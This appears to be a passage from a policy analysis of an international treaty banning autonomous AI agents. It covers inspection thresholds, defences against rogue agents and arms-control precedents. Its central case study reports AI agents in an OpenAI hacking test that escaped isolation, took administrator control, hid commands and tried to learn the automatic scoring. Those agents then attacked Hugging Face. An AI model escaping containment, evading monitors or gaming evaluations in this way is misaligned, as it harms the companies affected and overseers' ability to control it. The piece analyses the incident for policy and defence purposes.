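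Scher and colleagues' other technical checks were also aimed at training. For example, slow cables between chips would prevent a data centre from training large models but still let it run them, so they would not stop agents. The loop of code that turns a model into an agent can even run on an ordinary computer elsewhere, in which case an inspector at the data centre sees only text going in and out.

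Inspectors would need to sample that text to recognise agents. Requests to use tools, or hours of exchanges with no pause for a person to read them, would be good clues. But the samples would contain customers' secrets, and some permitted software also sends requests automatically. AI companies already monitor their services for users who want help with biological weapons, so the method is possible in principle. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is, and they consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an old one.

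### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Reports from people may be better evidence than data from machines. The draft protects anyone who in good faith reports hidden chips or forbidden training, along with their families. It cancels secrecy agreements that would silence them, forbids retaliation and requires parties to offer asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that the NPT and the IAEA's safeguards contain no such protection. Parties would also use their own satellites and spies, and promise not to interfere with each other's.

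Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on chip clusters of every size down to 16 chips, because even a secret state project involves many people. This is convincing for a data centre with thousands of chips, which needs builders, electricians and suppliers, but much less so for a single server. Two people could run one, and if both believe in the project, nobody is left to report it.

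### How many agents a hidden cluster could run

The capacity of a hidden group of chips can be estimated in two ways. The cautious estimate starts from Aguirre's figure of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for a model of GPT-4's class writing at the pace of human thought. Scher and colleagues give the speed of an H100 as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chip achieves half of that in practice, it can run

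(0.5 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) / (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.65 agents.

The higher estimate uses the throughput of a real service. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its operating figures for one day in February 2025. An average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, produced 168 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that day, or about 1,070 tokens per second for each chip. Users received around 21 tokens per second, so one chip could keep about 50 agents writing continuously at that speed.

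| | 16 chips | 100 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, cautious estimate | 26 | 165 | 1,650 |
| Agents, higher estimate | 800 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Power for the chips alone | 11 kW | 70 kW | 700 kW |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $0.5 million | $3 million | $31 million |
| Must the owner register them under the MIRI draft? | No | Yes | Yes |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 30, mainly because they are based on different models and writing speeds. The higher one probably overstates what a small group of chips can do, since DeepSeek gained efficiency by spreading its model over many machines. Agents also reread long records of their own work, which uses up capacity. But while they wait for their tools, the chips can serve other agents.

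A group of 100 chips is about six times the size at which the draft treaty requires registration, and a group of 1,000 is more than 60 times that size. If inspectors find either group undeclared, the owner has broken the treaty, and nobody has to prove that the chips were running agents.

Owners do not have to declare groups of 16 or fewer chips. Such a group is too slow to be much use for a forbidden training run, but it could run dozens of agents, and perhaps hundreds, from the first day, so the threshold suits a ban on training far better than a ban on agents. Scher and colleagues consider it possible to lower the threshold to eight chips, which would halve the number of agents each undeclared group could run but make the remaining groups harder to find.

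Limits on how many chips can be grouped together also restrict agents less than they restrict training. Training requires fast links between chips, but separate agents can run on separate servers. A hundred small servers can run roughly as many agents as one large cluster with the same chips.

### Open-weight models

A ban could in principle control agents by controlling the models they run on, but it is too late to do this for open-weight models that have already been released. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, and their draft limits only further training. Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, exceed the draft's limit for new models, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep them on a portable drive.

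The ban on chemical weapons is a weak precedent here. Like an open-weight model, the recipe for a nerve agent can't be withdrawn once it is public, but each batch uses up ingredients that a treaty can track, whereas copying a model uses up nothing. In this respect the model is more like a germ, which multiplies from a small sample, and a small server is like the laboratory that negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention couldn't work out how to inspect.

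After a ban begins, someone with a small server will still be able to break it by running an agent on the best open-weight model already published. Better software around the model could make that agent more capable over time. States that want a ban later therefore have a reason to restrict the publication of dangerous models now, even though this would leave more power with the companies and governments that keep theirs private.

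### Inspection when everyone has the same duties

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the CWC's, but they reversed the voting rule. A CWC inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Council vote to stop it, whereas an inspection under their draft needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft does provide faster access than the CWC, since a state must open the site within 24 hours of the decision by the draft's Council. But a universal ban should use the CWC's voting rule.

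The draft's annual limit could also be a problem, because no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the number. If intelligence had narrowed the search for a hidden server to 200 buildings, inspecting 20 of them at random would have a one in ten chance of finding it.

The draft shares information unequally too. Its technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, which also provide the auditors for high-risk organisations. Under a universal ban, Brazil or Kenya should be able to request an inspection in Virginia and see the result. The great powers will find this hard to accept. The United States rejected the biological protocol partly to protect military and commercial secrets, and its AI companies hold many secrets of both kinds.

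A universal ban would give inspectors an easier question to answer than a two-tier regime would. Suppose a two-tier regime licensed one power to run a million agents. If that power secretly ran 50,000 more in the same data centres, inspectors would have to detect a 5% excess among systems that all look alike. A universal ban would license no such fleet, so one confirmed agent outside the treaty's exceptions would be a breach.

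This advantage is smaller than it first appears, because a ban that spares chat assistants still lets huge data centres run the same models. Someone could hide a large number of forbidden agents there almost as well as among licensed agents. Preventing this would require either banning capable models altogether or letting inspectors read a sample of the models' output.

No combination of these methods would reliably find a few dozen agents on a small server. A treaty can survive some undetected cheating if the victims can respond without the banned weapon, as American officials believed in 1969 that they could to a biological attack. A government could accept this risk with agents only if it believed that ordinary defences would hold against as many agents as a cheater could hide.

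## Defending against rogue agents without running agents

Even a well-enforced ban would probably leave some agents running in secret. If one escaped, or its owner released it deliberately, governments that had given up their own agents would have to respond with people, ordinary software and whatever AI the ban still allowed. The best-documented defence against rogue agents so far is the response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The defenders were free to use agents and did, so one can ask at each stage whether they needed them.

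### The attack from the defenders' side

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first sign of the break-in came from a language model that sorts security alerts. A large network constantly records logins, errors and odd traffic, and most of these do not indicate an attack. The model picked out several records that together pointed to an intruder.

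Staff then gave a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to what Hugging Face calls analysis agents, also built on language models. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The staff had first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A log of an attack is full of attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

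The rest of the work was more traditional. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so any alert then may well have gone unseen until someone came to work.

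*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. No security team could respond to each action at that pace, but it doesn't need to, because replacing a stolen key blocks every later attempt to use it.

The agents were supposed to stay isolated inside OpenAI's hacking test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a much slower response on its own side:

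- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared software server, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and restricted access.
- Testing resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again.
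- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July another alert led staff back to the test. The next day they stopped it, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also compared notes with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

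Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, people had an alarm, a correct explanation of its source and the power to stop the test, but they did not grasp how serious it was. A rule requiring them to stop the test before investigating would have been more useful than a defensive agent.

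It is also unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and that they don't know why. The attackers were also fairly mild. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents that were trying to cause damage could have done far more in those four days.

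### Which tasks need an agent

The answers in the table are judgments based mainly on this one case.

| Task | Who or what did it in July 2026 | Possible without agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Network barriers at OpenAI, which failed | Mostly, but agents are better at finding unknown weaknesses |
| Detection | A model that sorts alerts at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI | Yes |
| Investigation | Analysis agents, directed by people | Yes, with a fixed program or many more people |
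| Containment | People | Yes, if they have prepared the switches |
| Removal | People | Yes, on machines they control |
| Repair | People | Yes, though agents may find similar holes faster |

Prevention offers the strongest case for agents. OpenAI calls it vital that organisations constantly attack their own systems with "red team" agents to find weaknesses. Networks change every day, and a small mistake can open a gap. An attacker's agents can also combine several flaws that look harmless individually. A non-agentic model can read code and point out suspected flaws, and a fixed program can check every night that known barriers still hold, but neither is likely to discover a long chain of small weaknesses. OpenAI sells agents and so has an interest in recommending them, but its argument is still convincing.

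Detection doesn't need an agent. Hugging Face's alert-sorting model assesses the alerts it is given and leaves the response to others. OpenAI has extended a similar system, in which a model reads another model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of cheating or escape. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company made this claim in hindsight and has an interest in it, and people may not act on a warning, as happened with the alert of 27 June.

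However, only whoever runs an agent can read its reasoning. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test answers. The METR investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The difference hardly mattered for fixing the vulnerabilities, but it could matter a great deal to a government trying to predict what a rogue agent will do next. Under a ban, someone running an agent secretly would be very unlikely to share its reasoning.

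Agents saved the most time during investigation. If a trained analyst needed one minute to understand each of the 17,600 actions, reviewing the log would take about 293 hours, or nearly four working days for a team of ten. Hugging Face says it avoided a delay of roughly this length.

Much of that saving may still be possible under a ban. A fixed program can cut the log into pieces, ask a language model the same questions about each piece, and collect the answers in a table. An analyst then reads the table and decides what to ask next. The model reads the log but doesn't control the next step, so the program is not an agent. Hugging Face does not explain how much freedom its analysis agents had, but a finished log suits this method well.

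The METR investigation was a harder job. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. Reading the messages and files alone, at a minute each, would take one person 29 working weeks. The investigators handed much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents" and used about $400,000 worth of free AI services. In a thread that The Code reposted, one of them wrote that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI systems that helped them. Investigators may not always be able to assume this, especially if the AI systems helping them are copies of the one under investigation.

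Rogue agents may also tamper with the evidence. The investigators found that agents had disguised some commands in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that finally reach its monitors and graders. The two accounts may concern different records. Either way, a defender needs to store logs where the agent can't write to them, which is ordinary engineering.

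Containment depends mostly on speed. The alert at OpenAI on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and almost five hours later an agent created another administrator account. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alert within another 30. It is also working on a mechanism that ends a test if nobody answers.

An automatic cut-off of this kind takes one step under a rule that people wrote in advance. It is not an agent, unlike the ministry's network-defence agents in the earlier example, which choose their own next action. The text of a ban should state that such cut-offs are not agents. Their main drawback is false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one machine in 10,000 each day, a company with 5,000 machines will have one cut off by mistake every two days on average. That may be fine for office computers but not for equipment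 in an operating theatre.

OpenAI has a poor record of removing rogue agents, but a lack of defensive agents has little to do with it. The rebuilt server kept agents off the internet for less than two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. More thorough cleaning would have prevented this. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists three measures that worked, only the last of which uses AI: replacing credentials in bulk, replacing machines from clean copies instead of patching them, and reconstructing the timeline with AI.

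The July attack was an easy case in one respect, because the models ran on OpenAI's chips and the company could end the agents by stopping the runs. Defenders have no such way to stop a rogue agent whose owner runs an open-weight model on a hidden server. Even if they removed it from every network they control, it could attack them again the next day.

### Hardened systems and narrow detectors

Most of OpenAI's changes since July are hardening: fewer routes out of its test machines, stricter separation between networks, and several independent barriers. If each of three barriers stops 80% of attempts, only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through when the failures are unrelated, but 20% get through when a single flaw opens all three.

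In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, published a brief on the July attack. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Some of the weaknesses would have been easy to fix. For example, the agents used working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in public, and a simple program can search for exposed credentials and cancel them.

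Opinions differ on how much hardening can achieve. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he acknowledged not knowing the details of OpenAI's setup. The Cloud Security Alliance considers basic security measures insufficient against autonomous agents. Both can be right, because good planning at one AI company could have kept these agents in but would not protect thousands of hospitals, towns and small firms from an agent released by somebody else. Many of them struggle to defend themselves against human criminals.

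Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the attack mainly as a fault in the models and neglected corporate oversight and legal liability. OpenAI's own timeline gives this objection considerable support. Liability would be less effective under a ban, though, because it works on companies that courts can identify and fine, and the remaining operators would be in hiding.

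Narrow detectors are cheaper than rebuilding a network. The Cloud Security Alliance lists several signs of an AI attacker, including many actions in parallel, pointless repetition, invented entries in logs and routes that a human would not take. A detector can look for these without being able to do anything else. Attackers can presumably learn to slow down and repeat themselves less, so the signs will become less reliable. Traps may stay useful for longer. For example, a defender can plant a fake password that no employee has reason to use, and anyone who tries it sets off an alarm. OpenAI is adding traps of this general kind.

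### Advisers that do not act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, proposed a more ambitious substitute with colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it, giving a probability for each answer, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. They suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. In defence, it could estimate which machines an intruder controls and what each possible response would break, and a person would choose the response.

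Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued in 2019 that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task, instead of one agent that does everything. One service might read logs, another propose a repair and a third test it, with people deciding what passes from one service to the next. This resembles the semi-autonomous systems that Mitchell and colleagues prefer.

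The UN panel's brief gives a good argument for such designs, although it does not recommend them. As Common Dreams quotes it, an AI system that does not seek goals may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands, and developers can often fix this by making it more competent. If a system pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's wishes, greater competence can make things worse. A bad adviser might tell a hospital to disconnect the wrong server, while a bad defensive agent might disconnect it, hide the evidence and keep operating.

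The drawback is the time people take to decide. If an adviser proposes 200 actions an hour and one person spends a minute on each, the queue grows by 140 actions an hour. The defenders can add staff or approve actions in batches, but tired people in a crisis will be tempted to stop checking properly. A short loop of code would also turn such an adviser into an agent, so a state that stocks up on advisers for defence has most of what it needs to break the ban quickly.

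Scientist AI and Drexler's services also began as research proposals rather than tested defences. GLM-5.2 is a more modest example of an adviser, but it has worked in a real emergency. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and check a model before an attack and keep it ready on their own machines. This advice conflicts with the earlier suggestion that governments restrict dangerous open-weight models. A treaty could ease the conflict by giving defenders everywhere access to a vetted model that does not refuse to analyse attack logs, but anyone who stole a copy could use it to attack.

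### Cutting off chips and networks

Shutting down the chips an agent runs on stops the agent, and this is the surest form of containment for an operator who knows where the agents are running. Even so, OpenAI did not report until 23 July, three days after it began containment, that it had shut down all work involving the affected family of models. On 29 July it found one more version still in use.

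If a rogue agent rents chips from a cloud company under a false name, the company may need days to find the account, though it can close it within minutes once it does. If nobody can identify the account, the company could switch off a whole data centre, which would cut off thousands of innocent customers. The chip registers proposed for inspection would also help defenders find out whom to call. They would not list a small private server, and if that server were in a state that refused to help, stopping the agent would mean acting against that state.

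Network cuts work on the same principle. A company can disconnect itself from the internet for a day at a known cost, but disconnecting a country would stop card payments, deliveries and much of its health service. It would also keep defenders from exchanging information, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were dealing with the same attack.

In a 2025 paper, RAND, an American research organisation, examined three even more drastic ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, and using specialised software to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. RAND was pessimistic about all three.

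The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require thousands of network operators to act together. An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would knock out power and water along with the computers, but copies of the rogue agent in protected or distant data centres would survive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Software that hunts rogue agents is the least destructive option, but if it chose its own actions, it would be an autonomous agent and the ban would forbid it.

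| Substitute | Speed | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened systems | Years to build, then immediate | High and continuing | Less convenient for users |
| Narrow detectors and traps | Seconds to minutes | Low | False alarms |
| Advisers that do not act | Minutes, plus time for people to decide | Moderate | Easy to turn into agents |
| Cutting off an account or data centre | Minutes to days | Low to high, depending on size | Innocent customers lose service |
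| Shutting down the global internet | Unknown, perhaps impossible | Enormous | Stops trade, health services and the defenders' own communications |
| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Seconds once ready | Catastrophic | Deaths from lost power and water, risk of nuclear war |

Hardening, detectors and advisers look adequate against a single intrusion, though slower than agents. If an agent has copied itself widely, the only options are closing accounts one by one or taking measures that might do more harm than the agent.

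### The case for equal agents

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that attackers already use agents without guardrails, that "defenders need the same capabilities", and that speed would be key (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Forlini also reports that earlier the same month the security company Sysdig had documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, so the worry extends beyond one accident at OpenAI.

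Delangue's company is built on open models, and he uses the argument to defend them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, used the same incident to argue that American models should not have limits where Chinese ones have none. Hugging Face's disclosure is more careful and says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Giving defenders "the same capabilities" as attackers could mean giving them a model that can analyze attack code equally well, or one that also chooses its own actions. Defenders plainly benefit from the first, but that doesn't show they need the second. In July, analysts needed a model that could analyze attack code, and people made the important decisions, some of them badly. The argument for equal autonomy is strongest where defenders must search for unknown weaknesses or respond to hundreds of moves an hour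 on many networks at once. The July attack tested this only in part, since the agents were not trying to cause damage and ran on chips that their owner could switch off.

Supporters of a ban reply that it also removes most sources of rogue agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading AI company's own testing, which a ban on running agents would have stopped. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. The panel also found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. If so, every additional fleet of agents is another possible source of escapes, including fleets that governments build for defence.

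This is a good reply to people who want to leave agents unregulated, but a much weaker argument against a two-tier regime, which would shut down the same companies' agents and leave only the enforcers'. Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether removing those as well is worth the loss in defence.

### A worked comparison

Invented figures can at least show which numbers matter. Suppose that five secret operators run agents whatever the treaty says, and that each has a 10% chance a year of an escape. Under a universal ban, defenders without agents stop 40% of escapes before they cause serious harm. The expected number of serious events a year is

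5 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.30.

Under a two-tier regime, the same five secret operators remain and five enforcers also run agents. The enforcers are more careful, with a 1% chance of an escape each, and with the help of their agents they stop 90% of all escapes. The expected number is now

(5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.055.

That is about one serious event every 18 years, against about one every three years under the ban. The enforcers' agents cause only a small share of the escapes. If the enforcers were as careless as the secret operators, the two-tier figure would rise only to 0.10. For the two regimes to be equally risky, each enforcer would need a 50% chance of an escape every year. On these assumptions, the difference between stopping 40% and stopping 90% matters more than almost anything else.

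One way for the ban to win is through resentment. States that may not have agents while others keep them could start secret programmes that they would not have started under an equal treaty. If *N* is the number of secret operators under the two-tier regime, the ban does better when

(0.10*N* + 0.05) × 0.10 > 0.30, or *N* > 29.5.

So the privilege would have to raise the number of secret operators from five to about 30, which seems high. The unequal nuclear treaty left only three nuclear-armed states outside it. Agents are far cheaper than nuclear weapons, so the privilege could add more secret operators than that. But many secret operators would be companies or criminals who don't care whether a treaty treats states equally.

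Better defences without agents would lower the bar:

| Escapes stopped under the ban | Serious events a year under the ban | Secret operators under two tiers at which the ban does better |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 30 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 20 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 5 |

The table makes the ban look somewhat better than it is, because it holds the two-tier success rate at 90% even though hardening hospitals and power grids would make them safer under either regime.

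The ban can also be safer if the enforcers misuse their agents. They might sabotage a rival's industry or spy on opponents at home, and other enforcers' agents may not stop them. Deliberate misuse would cancel the two-tier regime's advantage if it caused another 0.245 serious events a year, or about a 5% annual chance for each of the five enforcers. That seems plausible given how often great powers already break into each other's networks. Such an event should also count for more than an escape from a small server, because an enforcer would have many more agents and could keep using them.

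The harm from a shared failure depends heavily on what fails. Suppose all the enforcers' agents rely on similar models, and one flaw makes them all useless for defence in the same year. If nobody then stopped any escapes, there would be 0.55 serious events that year, and the ban would do better only if the yearly chance of such a flaw were about 49% or higher. If the flaw also made all five enforcers' agents escape, there would be 5.5 events, and a yearly chance of 4.5% would be enough.

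The July attack is a reason to take such a failure seriously. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They came from a small number of related models and passed methods on to each other, so their failures were far from independent. Enforcers could reduce this risk by using models with different origins, although few are on the market.

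Half the misuse and half the shared failure just described would together cancel the advantage of two tiers. On these figures, someone should prefer the two-tier regime, or a ban with licensed defensive agents, if they trust the enforcers and believe that agents greatly improve defence. Doubt about either is a reason to prefer the stricter ban.

Governments could narrow the disagreement about defence by running an experiment before signing any agreement. Two teams could protect copies of the same hospital network against the same attacking agents, one with defensive agents and the other with only hardened systems, detectors and advisers. If the team with agents stopped 90% of the attacks and the other stopped 80%, a universal ban would be much less risky than if the other stopped only 40%.

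## Exceptions: who may keep agents, how many and for how long

A government that doubts it can defend its networks without agents will ask to keep some. A ban could let current holders keep agents for a limited time, let every state keep the same small number permanently, or let one international body run them for everyone. The ban stays universal if the exception is open to all parties on the same terms and no holder can prolong or enlarge it alone. Some exceptions in past arms treaties meet these conditions, and others don't.

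### Ten years to destroy chemical weapons

The largest holders of chemical weapons could not comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention immediately. Russia and the United States together declared almost 68,000 tonnes of Category 1 weapons (those based on Schedule 1 chemicals), according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty forbids states to dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits, so both countries had to build special plants to destroy them.

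The treaty's detailed rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, required a holder to destroy at least 1% of its Category 1 weapons within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. The 1% deadline came a year after the deadline for testing the first destruction plant, so this step was in effect a trial run.

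Destroying equal percentages also narrows the gap between unequal stocks. If Russia and the United States had met the seven-year deadline exactly, Russia's lead would have shrunk from about 12,200 tonnes to 6,700. The annex calls this principle "levelling out" and says the order of destruction takes account of each party's interest in "undiminished security" during the process.

States that still held chemical weapons could maintain them under inspection, but could not modernise them, replace the poison or the munition bodies, or move them out of storage except to destroy them. Article IV, in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, requires a state that joins after the ten-year destruction period to destroy its weapons as soon as possible.

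Most declared holders of chemical weapons missed the deadlines for destroying them. OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006) reports that five of the six holders obtained extensions beyond the original date of 29 April 2007. The sixth, Albania, finished about ten weeks late. Russia and the United States got until 29 April 2012, the latest date the treaty allows. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90% of its Category 1 weapons, Russia 60% and Libya 54%, according to the OPCW.

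The treaty had no provision for a further extension. In December 2011 its members noted that the three countries would be late and, the Arms Control Association reports, told them to finish "in the shortest time possible", with extra reporting and monitoring. Koplow's *Train Wreck*, an American legal study, calls the American delay a blatant breach of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. Libya finished destroying its Category 1 stock in 2013, Russia in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. The U.S. Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* presents the American completion as meeting a commitment to finish by 30 September 2023, a date that is not in the treaty.

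Koplow is right about the law, but the exception did what the drafters wanted. The OPCW (2023) eventually verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons from all countries. The late states gained little from their delay, because they were guarding ageing weapons they had promised never to use. By contrast, a state that delayed giving up its AI agents could keep using them every day.

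### The American 2 percent reserve

The chemical weapons treaty nearly contained a much worse exception. President Bush's plan, which he took to the United Nations in September 1989, would have let the United States keep 2% of its stock until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. *U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the United States would still have had at least 500 tons while other countries were eliminating their weapons, and that a senior American official admitted the proposal was "widely unpopular" at the Geneva talks. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Wiping the Slate Clean*, blamed the reserve for helping to delay agreement for about 20 months.

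The reserve had a legitimate purpose, to deter states that stayed outside the ban. The Heritage Foundation objected that a total ban failed to "discriminate between responsible countries and likely aggressors". But someone has to decide which countries are responsible, and the United States had given itself that role.

The condition for ending the reserve was also bad. Four states are still outside the treaty. If the 2% rule had survived, the United States could probably still hold its 500 tons, because a single capable holdout would have justified keeping them. Bush (1991), in *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, removed the problem by unconditionally committing the United States to destroy its whole stock.

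### Article VI, a temporary privilege that did not end

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or percentage cuts and requires no inspections of the five recognised arsenals, so a nuclear-weapon state can keep saying indefinitely that it is willing to negotiate.

The only regular check is the treaty's review conference, which usually meets every five years and adopts its final document by consensus. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that the conference last agreed on one in 2010.

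Accounts differ on why the latest NPT review conference failed in May 2026. Jiji Press attributes the failure to differing views on nuclear disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and says that single regional issues also caused the two previous conferences to fail. The conference's president did not say who had blocked consensus, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Goodman's explanation seems better for the final deadlock, since the United States and Iran had clashed from the opening day. But negotiators had already weakened the disarmament language, and Geo News reports that they had removed a direct call on Russia and the United States to begin negotiating a successor to their expired arms treaty. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in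 *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

Even a successful conference would not have directly reduced the number of warheads. The nine nuclear-armed states, including four outside the recognised group, had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. This is far below the Cold War peak, but Russia and the United States made most of the cuts under separate agreements that, unlike Article VI, set numbers and dates.

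| | Chemical destruction timetable | American 2% reserve | Article VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 10 years, or 15 with an extension | When every capable state had joined | None |
| Who could prolong the exception | The treaty's members, up to the limit | Any capable state that stayed out | Any of the five holders |
| Result | Complete in 2023, late | Dropped in 1991 | Still in force |
| Compatible with a universal ban? | Yes | No | No |

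### A phase-out schedule for agents

A ban on agents could borrow the chemical timetable but would have to run much faster. Cutting each chemical deadline to a fifth gives a two-year schedule, which might read as follows:

1. Within 60 days, each party declares the chips on which its ministries and companies run agents, and what the agents do.
2. From then on, nobody may give a declared agent a more capable model or better software, except to repair security flaws.
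3. Each party cuts its agent work, measured in chip-hours, by 1% after 7 months, 20% after 12, 45% after 17 and 100% after 24.
4. Agents built for attack or for AI research stop within the first 12 months. Those that run hospitals and other essential services may stop last.
5. Two thirds of the parties may grant an essential service up to 12 more months. They may not extend the deadline for any other use.
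6. The end date holds even if some states have not joined, and a state that joins later gets no phase-out of its own.

The freeze on upgrades matters more than the percentages. If better software doubled the work that agents do on the same chips each year, a state that had cut its chip-hours by 45% after 17 months would still get almost one and a half times as much work from its agents as at the start. On the original chemical schedule, which reaches 45% after seven years, it would get about 70 times as much.

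If the treaty set the starting figure by counting agents on the day of signature, governments would have a strong incentive to run as many as possible until then. An average over the year before negotiations began would be harder to inflate, and cloud companies' billing records could help establish it.

Equal percentage cuts would suit the leading power better than its rival. Suppose one state uses a million chips for agents and another uses 200,000. The leader would still have five times as many until the last day if both cut by the same percentage. Under equal ceilings, like those in the Soviet-American accord of 1990, the leader would have to give up 800,000 chips before the other gave up any. Over two years, the difference may be small enough for the weaker power to accept equal percentage cuts.

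It is less clear what "destruction" would mean. The chemical treaty requires destruction to be essentially irreversible, but anyone who has kept a copy of a deleted agent can start it again in minutes. The phase-out would therefore consist of converting chips to permitted work and checking that they stayed converted. Conversion is quick, so a government could not use the chemical powers' excuse of technical delays. But its companies would need time to find other ways of doing the agents' work, and some would not be ready by the deadline. A state that missed a deadline should therefore have to switch off its overdue agents while it finished converting, so that it gained nothing by being late.

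With these clauses, a phase-out would keep the ban universal. It would treat states unequally for two years, because only states with agents have anything to phase out, but nobody could extend that period by declining to negotiate.

### Small stocks for protection

The chemical treaty also has an exception that never expires. Article II permits the use of toxic chemicals for purposes "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons". Laboratories need this exception because they can't be sure that a mask keeps out a nerve agent without testing it against that agent.

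For Schedule 1 chemicals the exception comes with numbers. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the main ones:

- A state may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for protection, research and medicine combined, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year.
- It must make these chemicals at a single small-scale facility, with the exceptions below. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total.
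- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories making less than 100 grams a year for these purposes need not declare it, but they may not work on protection.

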